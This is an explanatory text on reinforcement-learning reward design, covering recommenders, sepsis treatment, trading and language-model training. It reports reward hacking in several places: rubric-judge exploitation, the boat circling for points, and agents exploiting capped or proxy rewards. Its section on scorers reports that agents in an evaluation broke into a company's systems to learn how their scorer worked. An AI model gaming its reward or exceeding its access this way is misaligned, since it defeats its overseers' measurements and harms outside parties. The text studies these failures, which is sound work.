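Waiting six months for each result is impractical when new content appears every day. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and Lalmas, 2023), a paper from the University of Manchester and the audio service Spotify, describes a system for finding out which new items will satisfy users in the long term, when the full reward takes several weeks to observe. The system uses a model trained on past items to predict the full reward from the data available so far, and updates the prediction as more data arrives.

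For example, suppose the long-term measure is the number of days on which a listener plays a new podcast over two months. Past podcasts average 8 days, with a variance of 4. Based on listening in the first week, the prediction for the new podcast is 12 days. If that prediction also has an error variance of 4, the two figures get equal weight and the new estimate is 10. If early listening is a less accurate predictor, with an error variance of 12, it gets a quarter of the weight and the estimate is 9. The system also tracks how uncertain each estimate is, so it can keep showing podcasts that might turn out well.

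A later version, *Impatient Bandits* (2025), reports an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a system, on a service with hundreds of millions of users. The method clearly outperformed both a system rewarded for short-term signals and one that waited for the full outcome. Its advantage depends on how well the early signals predict the late ones. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (2018) uses signals such as how much of a book a customer has read so far. It found that its method did no worse than the baseline when the signals were uninformative.

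### Rewards for treating sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree about how much to give and when. Researchers have trained many agents on hospital records to choose the doses, usually from five levels of each treatment, which makes 25 possible actions.

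The simplest choice is to reward survival alone. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) considers this less prone to misspecification than a reward with intermediate measures, but notes that a sparse reward makes learning less efficient and estimates of a policy's value noisier. The designer still has to decide when to count survivors. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, count them when they leave intensive care rather than after 90 days, because an agent cannot control what happens after discharge, but this means that a patient who dies a week after discharge counts as a success.

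Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, added two intermediate measures to the reward. One is the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24, higher for sicker patients. The other is lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) kept these measures but changed their weights. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead trained a network to predict each patient's risk of death and rewarded the agent whenever the predicted risk fell.

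| Source | Reward at each step | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, baseline | 0 | +100 for survival, −100 for death |
| Raghu and colleagues | −0.025 if SOFA is unchanged and above zero; −0.125 × rise in SOFA; −2 × tanh(rise in lactate) | +15 or −15 |
| *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis* | −0.1 × SOFA; −1 × rise in SOFA; −2 × tanh(rise in lactate) | +25 or −25 |
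| *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies* | Fall in the log-odds of death | None |

The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so a change in lactate can't add or subtract more than 2 from the reward. Raghu and colleagues chose tanh and small weights to keep the intermediate rewards from outweighing the final one. The weights also imply a medical judgement about how much lactate matters relative to the SOFA score. In their version, a one-unit fall in lactate earns 1.52, as much as a 12-point fall in the SOFA score. In the 2022 version, it earns as much as a 1.5-point fall.

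Because the reward for changes in lactate is capped, the agent can gain when a patient's lactate rises sharply and then falls gradually. If lactate jumps by 4 units in one step, the agent loses 2.00. If it then falls by 1 unit in each of the next four steps, the agent gains 6.09. Lactate is back where it started, but the agent is 4.09 ahead, as much as it would gain from raising the chance of survival by nearly 14 percentage points. The same fault let an agent earn points by riding a bicycle in circles. Without discounting, the reward for falling risk avoids this fault because rises and falls cancel, as in potential-based shaping.

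Another weakness of the SOFA score as a reward is that the treatment itself affects it. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the score's cardiovascular component counts the dose of vasopressor. Under the standard scale, a patient on a high dose of norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, scores 4 on this component, while a patient with low blood pressure and no drug scores 1. Stopping the drug can therefore improve the score by 3 points while the patient gets worse.

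### How the treatment changes with the reward

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) trained one algorithm with different rewards on the records of 7,956 patients. The short-term reward was the fall in predicted risk of death. The long-term rewards combined, in various proportions, the SOFA score at the end of the stay and how long the patient lived. All the long-term rewards led the agent to give high doses of fluid more often. In one version, it gave the maximum dose 40% of the time.

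Lu and colleagues do not say which policy is better, because nobody knows the right answer. Some of the difference between the policies may also come from unstable training. Runs that differed only in their random starting weights recommended different doses, although the resulting policies had similar estimated values. This variation was larger with the long-term rewards. Leaving earlier treatments out of the state also made the agent recommend much more aggressive treatment with the same reward.

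A reward for survival is the same for a patient who goes home well and one who leaves with failing kidneys. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) had a language model read discharge summaries and grade each hospital stay from 1 to 5, with three grades for survivors and two for deaths. They trained a reward function to give higher returns to stays with higher grades, much as developers of language models train reward models on human comparisons. Compared with policies trained on outcome-based rewards, the resulting policy was associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, while mortality was about the same.

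*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals to study when to start vasopressin, which doctors may add when norepinephrine is not enough. The reward combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, the SOFA score and the norepinephrine dose. In the external test data, the learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while 31% actually received it. Patients whose treatment matched the rule had 19% lower odds of dying.

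This association was no longer statistically significant when the researchers gave every component of the reward the same weight, or when they lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.95. Vasopressin also lets doctors use less norepinephrine. If the reward counts a lower norepinephrine dose as an improvement, as seems likely, the agent can be rewarded for starting vasopressin even when it does nothing for survival. Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in mortality, according to *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's critical-care review of the study.

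### Judging a policy on past records

Hospitals can't let an untested agent treat patients to measure its return, so researchers estimate the return from records of past patients, usually by importance sampling. This method gives more weight to patients whose treatment the new policy would have been likely to choose. If the policy allows only one action in each situation, a patient counts only if the doctors chose that action at every step. If doctors have an 80% chance of agreeing with the policy at each step and a stay has 18 steps, only 0.8^18, or about 1.8%, of patients count, which is about 180 patients in a database of 10,000.

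The remaining patients may also be unusual. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) considers a policy of never treating critically ill patients. Doctors rarely withhold treatment from such patients, so few recorded deaths would count against the policy, and its estimated value could be very high. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) cites a related concern about training, that an agent may recommend dangerous treatments for the sickest patients because common treatments reliably earn low rewards in this group, while rare ones can look good by chance.

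*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) is a reply to critics from the designers of the AI Clinician, a 2018 sepsis agent. They say that when a doctor and the agent disagree, the records support little inference about either, regardless of which was right. They also see no sign that their policy favoured the least sick patients, but accept that such evaluation is very difficult and that their estimates may be biased. Their reply answers the charge that the method favours the agent, but it also implies that the records provide the least evidence about the decisions the agent would change.

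In a re-analysis, *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compared three simple rules for giving intravenous fluid, using an estimator that accounts for unrecorded treatments. Always giving fluid came out best, ahead of giving it only above a certain SOFA score and of never giving it. The paper concludes that accounting for unrecorded treatments may change which policy looks best.

Only a prospective trial can settle the matter. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes a study of the software's reliability in four intensive care units. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study*, a registry entry, lists a bedside pilot with 64 participants as not yet recruiting and describes it as preparation for a large randomised trial. Such a trial would also need an outcome measure, and survival is no longer the default. The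 ARISE FLUIDS trial of early sepsis treatment, for example, measured days alive and out of hospital, according to Critical Care Reviews' *ARISE FLUIDS*.

### Why profit is a poor reward for a cautious trader

Profit is easy to measure, but an agent that maximises expected profit may bet in a way that almost certainly ruins it. Suppose it can repeatedly bet any share of its money at even odds on an event with a 60% chance. Each unit it stakes gains 0.2 on average, so the agent stakes everything every time. After ten bets, its expected wealth is 6.2 times the original, the most that any policy can achieve, but it has a 99.4% chance of holding nothing and a 0.6% chance of holding 1,024 times its original money.

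A designer can avoid this by rewarding the change in the logarithm of wealth. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio of final to starting wealth, and losing everything gives a reward of minus infinity. The best policy is then to stake 20% of the money each time. Other traders may be more or less cautious, and the designer has to find out which.

Banks and funds face a similar choice when they execute a large order. Selling many shares at once pushes the price down, but selling slowly leaves the seller exposed to price changes. Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss proposed what became the standard objective around 2000. As *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Execution via a Conditional Value-at-Risk Objective* (2022) describes it, the seller minimises a combination of the expected cost and its variance:

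expected cost + λ × variance of cost

Suppose a trader has to sell 10,000 shares in two blocks. Each thousand shares in a block lowers the price of that block by 1 cent, so selling n thousand costs 10n² dollars. The price change between the blocks has a standard deviation of 10 cents. With λ = 0.001, the choices compare as follows.

| First block | Second block | Expected cost | Standard deviation | Objective |
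|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | $1,000 | $0 | 1,000 |
| 6,667 | 3,333 | $556 | $333 | 667 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | $500 | $500 | 750 |

A trader who cared only about expected profit would sell the shares in two equal blocks. With a variance penalty, the best plan is to sell two-thirds of the shares first, which costs $56 more on average but cuts the standard deviation by a third.

If the trader fixes the schedule in advance and price movements are independent, the variance is a sum over steps. The designer can then penalize the agent at each step for the square of the number of shares it sells and the square of the number it still holds, as in the linear-quadratic regulator. This no longer works if the agent reacts to prices. The 2022 paper cites a finding by Lorenz and Almgren that a seller can improve the objective by trading more aggressively after a favourable price move. Selling this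 way costs more, which uses up part of the windfall. This lowers the variance by bringing good outcomes closer to bad ones, though not every trader would consider it prudent.

An exponential utility expresses the dislike of risk without a variance term. If the profit Π follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, then

E[e^(−λΠ)] = e^(−λm + λ²v/2)

so minimising the left side means maximising m − (λ/2)v, which is the same trade-off between mean and variance. *Optimal execution in a fractional setting with reinforcement learning* (2026) uses this objective for simulated prices whose past movements help to predict future ones. Its agent outperformed the Almgren-Chriss schedule whenever prices were predictable in this way, and recovered that schedule when they were not.

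Reinforcement learning can also adjust an existing trading schedule. In *A reinforcement learning extension to the Almgren-Chriss framework for optimal trade execution*, Hendricks and Wilcox (2014) let an agent scale each trade up or down according to current volumes and the gap between buying and selling prices. On a sample of South African shares, this reduced the shortfall (the loss relative to the price when the order arrived) by up to 10.3% on average.

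### Rewarding gains relative to risk

Investors often judge a trading strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average percentage gain (usually measured above a safe interest rate) divided by its standard deviation. The ratio describes a whole record, so no single step has one. In *Learning to Trade via Direct Reinforcement* (2001), John Moody and Matthew Saffell turned it into a reward by asking how much the latest gain, R, changes a running estimate of the ratio. Let A be the running average of the gains and B the running average of their squares. Apart from a constant factor, the reward is

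[B(R − A) − ½A(R² − B)] / (B − A²)^(3/2)

The state has to include A and B for this reward to be Markov. For a strategy that has gained 1% per period on average with a standard deviation of 2%, A is 1 and B is 5, which gives the following rewards.

| Latest gain | −3% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 9% | 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −2.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.25 | −1.00 |

The penalty for a 3% loss is larger than the reward for any gain, as a cautious trader would want. But the reward peaks at a gain of 5%, and a gain of 11% is penalized, because an exceptional profit raises the standard deviation by proportionally more than it raises the average. Few investors would object to such a profit, so Moody and Saffell also tried a version that replaces the standard deviation with a measure of losses alone.

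## What are language models rewarded for?

The quality of a language model's explanation, medical advice or short story isn't already a number, as a trader's profit is, so developers have to create one to use as the reward. They do this mainly with a model that predicts what people would prefer, a program that checks the answer, or a written list of criteria.

### Text as a trajectory

A language model writes one token at a time. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, which gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The next state is the old text with the new token added, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of token. If the model can use tools such as a search engine, the environment also adds text, which the model can't predict with certainty. An episode ends when the model produces an end-of-answer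 marker or reaches a length limit.

A language model's state contains the whole text, so a reward for the finished answer is automatically Markov. The delivery robot, by contrast, needed extra memory to record whether it had collected a signature.

The reward usually comes once, at the last token, and γ is usually 1. A lower γ would favour short answers, just as it favoured short formulas for predicting stock returns. Even with γ = 0.999, a correct answer of 5,000 tokens would be worth about 1/55 as much as one of 1,000. Developers who want shorter answers usually add a separate term for length to the reward.

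### The cost of drifting from the starting model

Reinforcement learning starts from a model that already writes fluently. A reward for correct sums gives it no reason to stay fluent, so developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual objective as

expected reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

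where π_ref is the starting model and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty splits into a cost for each token:

cost of token a in state s = β × ln[π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses β = 0.1. At that value, the penalty for a token whose probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.5 is 0.1 × ln 5, or 0.16. The penalty is negative for a token that has become less likely, but the average over the model's own choices is never below zero.

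The coefficient β works like a control engineer's weight on effort. For a given prompt, the policy that maximises the objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(answer) × e^(reward/β)

Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The best policy is then correct 23% of the time with β = 1, 45% of the time with β = 0.5, and almost always with β = 0.1.

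*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the reward included a length penalty but no drift penalty. English speakers choose between "I think that it rained" and "I think it rained" by context, but the models chose the version without "that" more than 98% of the time, however small the length penalty was. They still solved their task, and nobody had told them to drop the word. The experiment is a proof of concept, but it suggests how a reward can change features of language that its designer never considered.

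### Reward models

The first source of reward is human comparison. People see two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices. The standard link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

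If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. The chance is 88% if the gap between the scores is 2, and 50% if the scores are equal. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so if three people in four prefer A, the gap should settle near ln 3, or 1.10.

The predictions depend only on the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt would leave the predictions unchanged, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself, and comparing scores across prompts can be misleading.

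The formula also combines people's conflicting preferences into a single ranking. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a long one. The short answer then scores 0.41 more, and a policy that maximises the score alone will always give it. If the drift penalty has weight β = 1 and the starting model wrote both answers equally often, the best policy gives the short answer 60% of the time, matching the split in preferences. The size of the drift penalty therefore affects how much the minority's preference counts.

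Reward models can also change the length of answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training on verified answers with training on a reward model's scores. On open-ended requests, the untrained model wrote 668 tokens on average. Training with a verifier cut this to about 440, while training with a reward model produced averages ranging from 400 tokens with mathematical training prompts to 729 with chat prompts. On another benchmark, correcting for length and formatting lowered the win rates of the models trained on open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points but did not change their ranking. Longer answers therefore explained only part of the gain.

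Some developers have stopped using this kind of reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes replacing it with a language model that reasons about whether an answer meets written criteria before scoring it. The model being trained does the judging itself, and learns to judge and to answer at the same time. According to the report, this gives robust scores with few human annotations. One risk is that a model that misses an error when writing may also miss it when judging.

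### Verifiable rewards

For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made training on such checks widely known. Its first version, R1-Zero, learned from two rewards. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer to a mathematical problem matched the known solution, or whether the model's code passed tests. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because it expected R1-Zero to exploit them.

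The two rewards did not cover readability or choice of language, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the released model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which slightly reduced accuracy.

If the check behind a reward is flawed, a model can learn to score well without doing the task better. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos and scored it with a metric that matched its words against a reference list and ignored repeated synonyms. Naming more emotions raised the chance of a match, so the model learned to produce long lists of them. The designers then multiplied the score by a length penalty that lowered it more for longer lists.

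### From rewards to training signals

The training algorithm has to turn these rewards into changes in token probabilities. A common method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct answer and lowers that of the tokens in the wrong ones. GRPO uses the group mean to estimate the prompt's value, so it doesn't need a separate network to predict values.

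If all the answers to a prompt score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Bansal and colleagues calculate that with eight answers and a 10% chance of success for each, all eight fail 43% of the time. At a 50% chance, all eight score the same less than 1% of the time. The model therefore often gets no signal from hard problems, where it has the most to learn.

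A more finely graded reward can help. Bansal and colleagues trained a model to rewrite search queries. Scores differed within 6.5% of the groups when the reward was either 1 or 0, and within 44% when it combined a graded measure of the search results with a rubric based on experts' judgements. Retrieval also improved by up to 6% with the combined reward.

When answers nearly tie, dividing by the standard deviation gives a trivial preference of the judge as much influence as a correct solution. For example, scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant without the division, which gives the best answer an advantage of 0.0075 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

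### Rewarding the answer or each step

GRPO usually gives every token of an answer the same advantage. If a solution contains a mistake that the model later corrects, training reinforces the mistake as well. Over many answers, useful steps should appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones, but it can take many samples for the difference to show.

Designers can instead score each step of a solution with a process reward model. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported using reward models to choose among finished solutions to competition problems. A model trained on human judgements of individual steps picked a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers alone. This is an easier test than using the scores as a training reward, because the policy had no chance to adapt to the scorer's mistakes. DeepSeek tried step rewards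 for R1 but gave them up after finding that steps were hard to define, intermediate steps were hard to check, and the scorer could be exploited.

The designer must also choose how to combine the step scores. If each correct step earns 0.1, the model can raise its return by adding trivial steps, much as the bicycle earned points by circling. If the designer instead multiplies the steps' probabilities of being correct, extra steps can't raise the return, because no probability exceeds 1. But this method favours solutions with fewer steps. Ten steps that are each 95% likely to be correct give 0.60, and twenty give 0.36.

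A designer can also reward a step by how much it changes the chance of success. Suppose the model completes a partial solution 16 times and succeeds 12 times. After it adds one more step, only 4 of 16 new completions succeed, so that step's reward is 4/16 − 12/16 = −0.5. When the rewards for all the steps are added up, the intermediate estimates cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so padding a solution with extra steps doesn't raise its total reward. This method takes a lot of computation, since a 20-step solution needs about 320 extra completions.

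*DeepSeek-V4* uses another method to get a signal at every token. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models, for fields such as mathematics and coding, with rewards for whole answers. It then had a single model write its own answers and trained it to move its probabilities at each token towards those of the relevant specialist. The training again uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure distance, but here to pull the model towards a specialist instead of keeping it near its starting point. This method doesn't require judging steps, but it can only pass on what the specialists have already learned.

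### Length, style and tools

Many designers now add reward terms for qualities other than accuracy and format. Three papers show how the weights on these terms vary with the task. *OmniVChat* (2026) trains models for conversation about sound and video, *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains an agent that searches for answers, and *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains an agent that writes research reports.

| Weight on | *OmniVChat* | *One Policy, Any Budget* | *DEEPRUBRIC* |
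|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness or content | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Format | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Length or efficiency | 0.1 | 0.05 | none |
| Style | 0.5 | none | none |
| Tools or searches | none | up to 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Citations | none | none | 0.2 |

In a weighted sum, a high score for one quality can make up for a low score for another. With the weights in *OmniVChat*, a completely wrong reply in perfect format and style earns 1.0 for those two qualities, as much as a completely correct reply earns for its correctness. *WideSeek-R1* (2026) prevents good content from making up for an invalid format by giving any answer in an invalid format a reward of zero.

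*WideSeek-R1* also rewards its agents for using a web browser at least once. This suits a task that requires broad research, though a single pointless visit would earn the reward. *ToolSciVer* (2026), where a model checks scientific claims against figures and tables, instead gives more reward to correct answers that use few tool calls, and penalises malformed ones. Many of its claims can be checked without a tool, so rewarding all tool use would encourage unnecessary calls.

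Length penalties are the riskiest of these additions. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) tested two rewards with an explicit length term, one of which gave accuracy five times the weight of length. With both, the model learned to write as little as possible, and its accuracy fell to zero. One possible cause is the way GRPO scales rewards. When all the answers to a hard problem are wrong, their accuracy scores are equal and only their lengths differ. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which gives the shortest wrong answer as large an advantage as a correct one would get, however heavily accuracy is weighted.

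The remedies fit this explanation. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) compares lengths only among answers that are already good enough, sets a length budget based on the shorter ones, and penalises only the length beyond it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a penalty that depends on how many of the model's attempts at a prompt succeed. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* drops the penalty and gives the model a fixed number of tokens to share among several problems.

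*RecGPT-Mobile-V2* also multiplies the quality score by a discount for length instead of adding a bonus for brevity. Suppose a long answer has a quality of 0.9 and a short one 0.3. A 30% discount would lower the long answer's score to 0.63, which is still higher than 0.3. If the short answer received a bonus of 0.7 instead, it would score 1.0, higher than the long answer's 0.9.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes training separate specialist models with different length penalties, then combining them into one model with three reasoning modes, so the user can choose how long the model thinks.

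### Rubric rewards

Medical advice and fiction have no answer key, but an expert can often write a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain or avoid. Each criterion gets a weight, which is negative for something the answer should avoid, and a language model judges which criteria the answer meets. The following rubric is an invented example for a question about sudden chest pain.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
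|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists other warning signs | 3 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests waiting a few hours first | −4 | No | Yes |
| Total | | 7 | 6 |
| Total divided by the positive weights | | 0.70 | 0.60 |

HealthBench, a widely used set of health conversations with rubrics, scores answers this way. Another version gives credit for avoiding the undesirable behaviour and divides by the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so A scores 11/14 (0.79) and B scores 10/14 (0.71). For any one prompt, the two versions differ only by a shift and a change of scale. GRPO removes both, so the two versions give identical advantages.

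The larger problem is that answer B, which tells a patient with chest pain to wait, scores almost as well as A. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases by marking some criteria as essential. An answer that fails an essential criterion scores zero, as does one that is repetitive, mixes languages or is too long.

Yu and colleagues let the judge decide as little as possible. If a criterion has a definite answer, such as a time or a number, a language model extracts the value from the response without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. In tests on questions about images, models trained with this method had small but consistent gains over models trained by checking final answers alone, averaging 0.8 to 1.7 points across three sets of training data and 15 benchmarks.

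Shan and Shao's August 2026 survey sorts rubric methods by where the criteria come from. Some apply fixed principles to every prompt, some write a new rubric for each prompt, some score the steps of the reasoning, and some revise the criteria as the model improves. Shan and Shao argue that rubrics are easier to understand and control than a single learned score. They also interpret reward hacking as overfitting to one wording of what people want, and warn that criteria that change with the model may drift from their original purpose.

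### Reward hacking under rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured how much of a model's improvement under a rubric was genuine. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and asked three frontier models whether the answers met them. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

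| Training judge | Subject | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In about a third of the errors, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In another third, the judge credited a point that the answer never stated. In the rest, the answer was merely on the right topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of error, but about a seventh as many.

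The HealthBench score of the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Judges who used the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original model, but judges who compared the answers without a rubric preferred the original. Even with the strong judge, training had made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things.

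Nobody knows the true quality of these answers, so it is hard to say exactly when hacking begins. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a known flaw to the reward. They raised the judge's score by 0.5 whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing or self-praise. They recorded the score with and without the bonus, so they could see when the two diverged. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of task and feature, starting between steps 68 and 478.

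Hacking began sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to occur in good answers. On an instruction-following task, it began at step 116 when the bonus favoured words that were slightly more common in successful answers, but only at step 478 when it favoured self-praise, which was less common in them. On HealthBench, training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4. A bonus of 0.5 is probably larger than most natural biases, so the experiment is better evidence of how hacking develops than of how common it is.

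Motwani and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a model to write fiction. With a fixed rubric, the training reward kept rising, but the model's win rate against its original version stopped improving after a few hundred steps. They therefore had the judge compare answers in pairs and added a new criterion every 100 steps, giving it half of the total weight. The win rate reached about 75% by step 1,300, compared with 55–65% for the fixed rubric. Human readers preferred the new model's stories to those of the original model in 70.5% of comparisons.

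### How accurate does the judge have to be?

A September 2026 paper appears to support the opposite conclusion. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using up to twelve judges, and had three frontier models grade the results. On a scale where a perfect answer scores 1, models trained with Gemma 4 26B, an open model, scored on average within 0.01 of those trained with the best judge. Gemma cost about 99% less to run than the frontier graders. A judge's agreement with those graders did not reliably predict how well the models trained with it would perform.

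The paper's results depend on the choice of judge. Training with the weakest judge made the smallest model worse, and an 8-billion-parameter model that judged its own answers also ended below its starting score. A rule that chose the cheapest acceptable judge captured 82% of the possible improvement on average, but only 46% on the full set of medical questions.

Differences between the experiments explain much of the conflict. Plesner and colleagues' runs lasted about 100 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues' weakly judged model was still improving at that point, and four of the six cases of hacking in the June experiment began later. The comparison is rough because step sizes differ between studies, but short runs are clearly less likely to reveal the problem.

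The graders differ too. Plesner and colleagues had frontier models grade the finished answers against rubrics, so they could not detect the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found only when judges graded without the rubric. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test specifically for reward hacking. A cheap judge may also be a good one, since GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the May study, is an open model that costs far less than a frontier grader.

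The effect of a checker's errors depends on whether they are random as well as how many there are. If a checker gives the wrong verdict at random 20% of the time, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so training still favours the correct answer. An earlier study by Plesner and two colleagues found that random error rates of up to 20% in coding tests lowered the final score by only about one point. But GPT-4o-mini's errors on science questions were far from random. It wrongly credited 20% of criteria and wrongly rejected only 4%, and a model can learn which answers receive undeserved credit.

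The evidence so far supports using a cheap judge for a short run if its errors are few or unsystematic. The most direct test would be to train with the recommended cheap judges for several hundred steps and then compare the answers without a rubric, but none of these studies has done this.

### Agents that investigate their scorer

An agent with tools may be able to look for its scorer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in an investigation published in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

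This was a test, not a training run, so it does not show that a particular reward caused the behaviour. It does suggest that Sutton and Barto's condition, that an agent must not be able to change its own reward, is harder to meet when the agent can write code and use a network. Such an agent might be able to reach the program that computes its score, which the delivery robot could not.

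## How can a designer tell whether a reward is right?

The simplest test of a reward function is to train an agent on it and watch what it does. In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI describes training an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, with the game's score as the reward. The goal of the game is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the score counts targets hit along the course instead of progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

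DeepMind (2020) later described the points for targets as a shaping reward, but by OpenAI's account, nobody had added them. They were the game's own score, which the researchers had assumed would reflect success in the race. Safe shaping would not have helped, because it only prevents added rewards from undermining a correct reward, and here the original reward was wrong.

### When a more capable agent does worse

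Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied such failures systematically. They wrote nine faulty rewards, or proxies, for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game. Some proxies gave an aim the wrong weight, for example by penalizing lane changes too little. Others measured the wrong thing, such as average speed instead of commuting time. For each proxy, they wrote a "true" reward that represented what the designer wanted. They then trained agents on each proxy, mostly varying the size of the neural network, and measured both rewards.

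Larger networks usually earned more proxy reward. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell, and in four of those it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway, and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks merged, which slowed the other cars a little, while large networks kept the car stopped on the ramp.

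Suppose the reward is the average speed of all the cars, with 19 on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges and everyone slows to 25 metres per second, the average is 25. If it sits still on the ramp and the others drive at 30, the average is 28.5, so the reward is higher even though that car never reaches its destination. A designer who had tested this reward only with a small neural network would have seen the car merge properly and concluded that the reward was fine.

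The insulin task is one of the less convincing of the five failures. The proxy was medical risk, and the true reward was the patient's expected cost. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, so their treatment cost more overall. Many patients would still choose that treatment, so this case shows a disagreement about the goal more than an agent exploiting a flaw.

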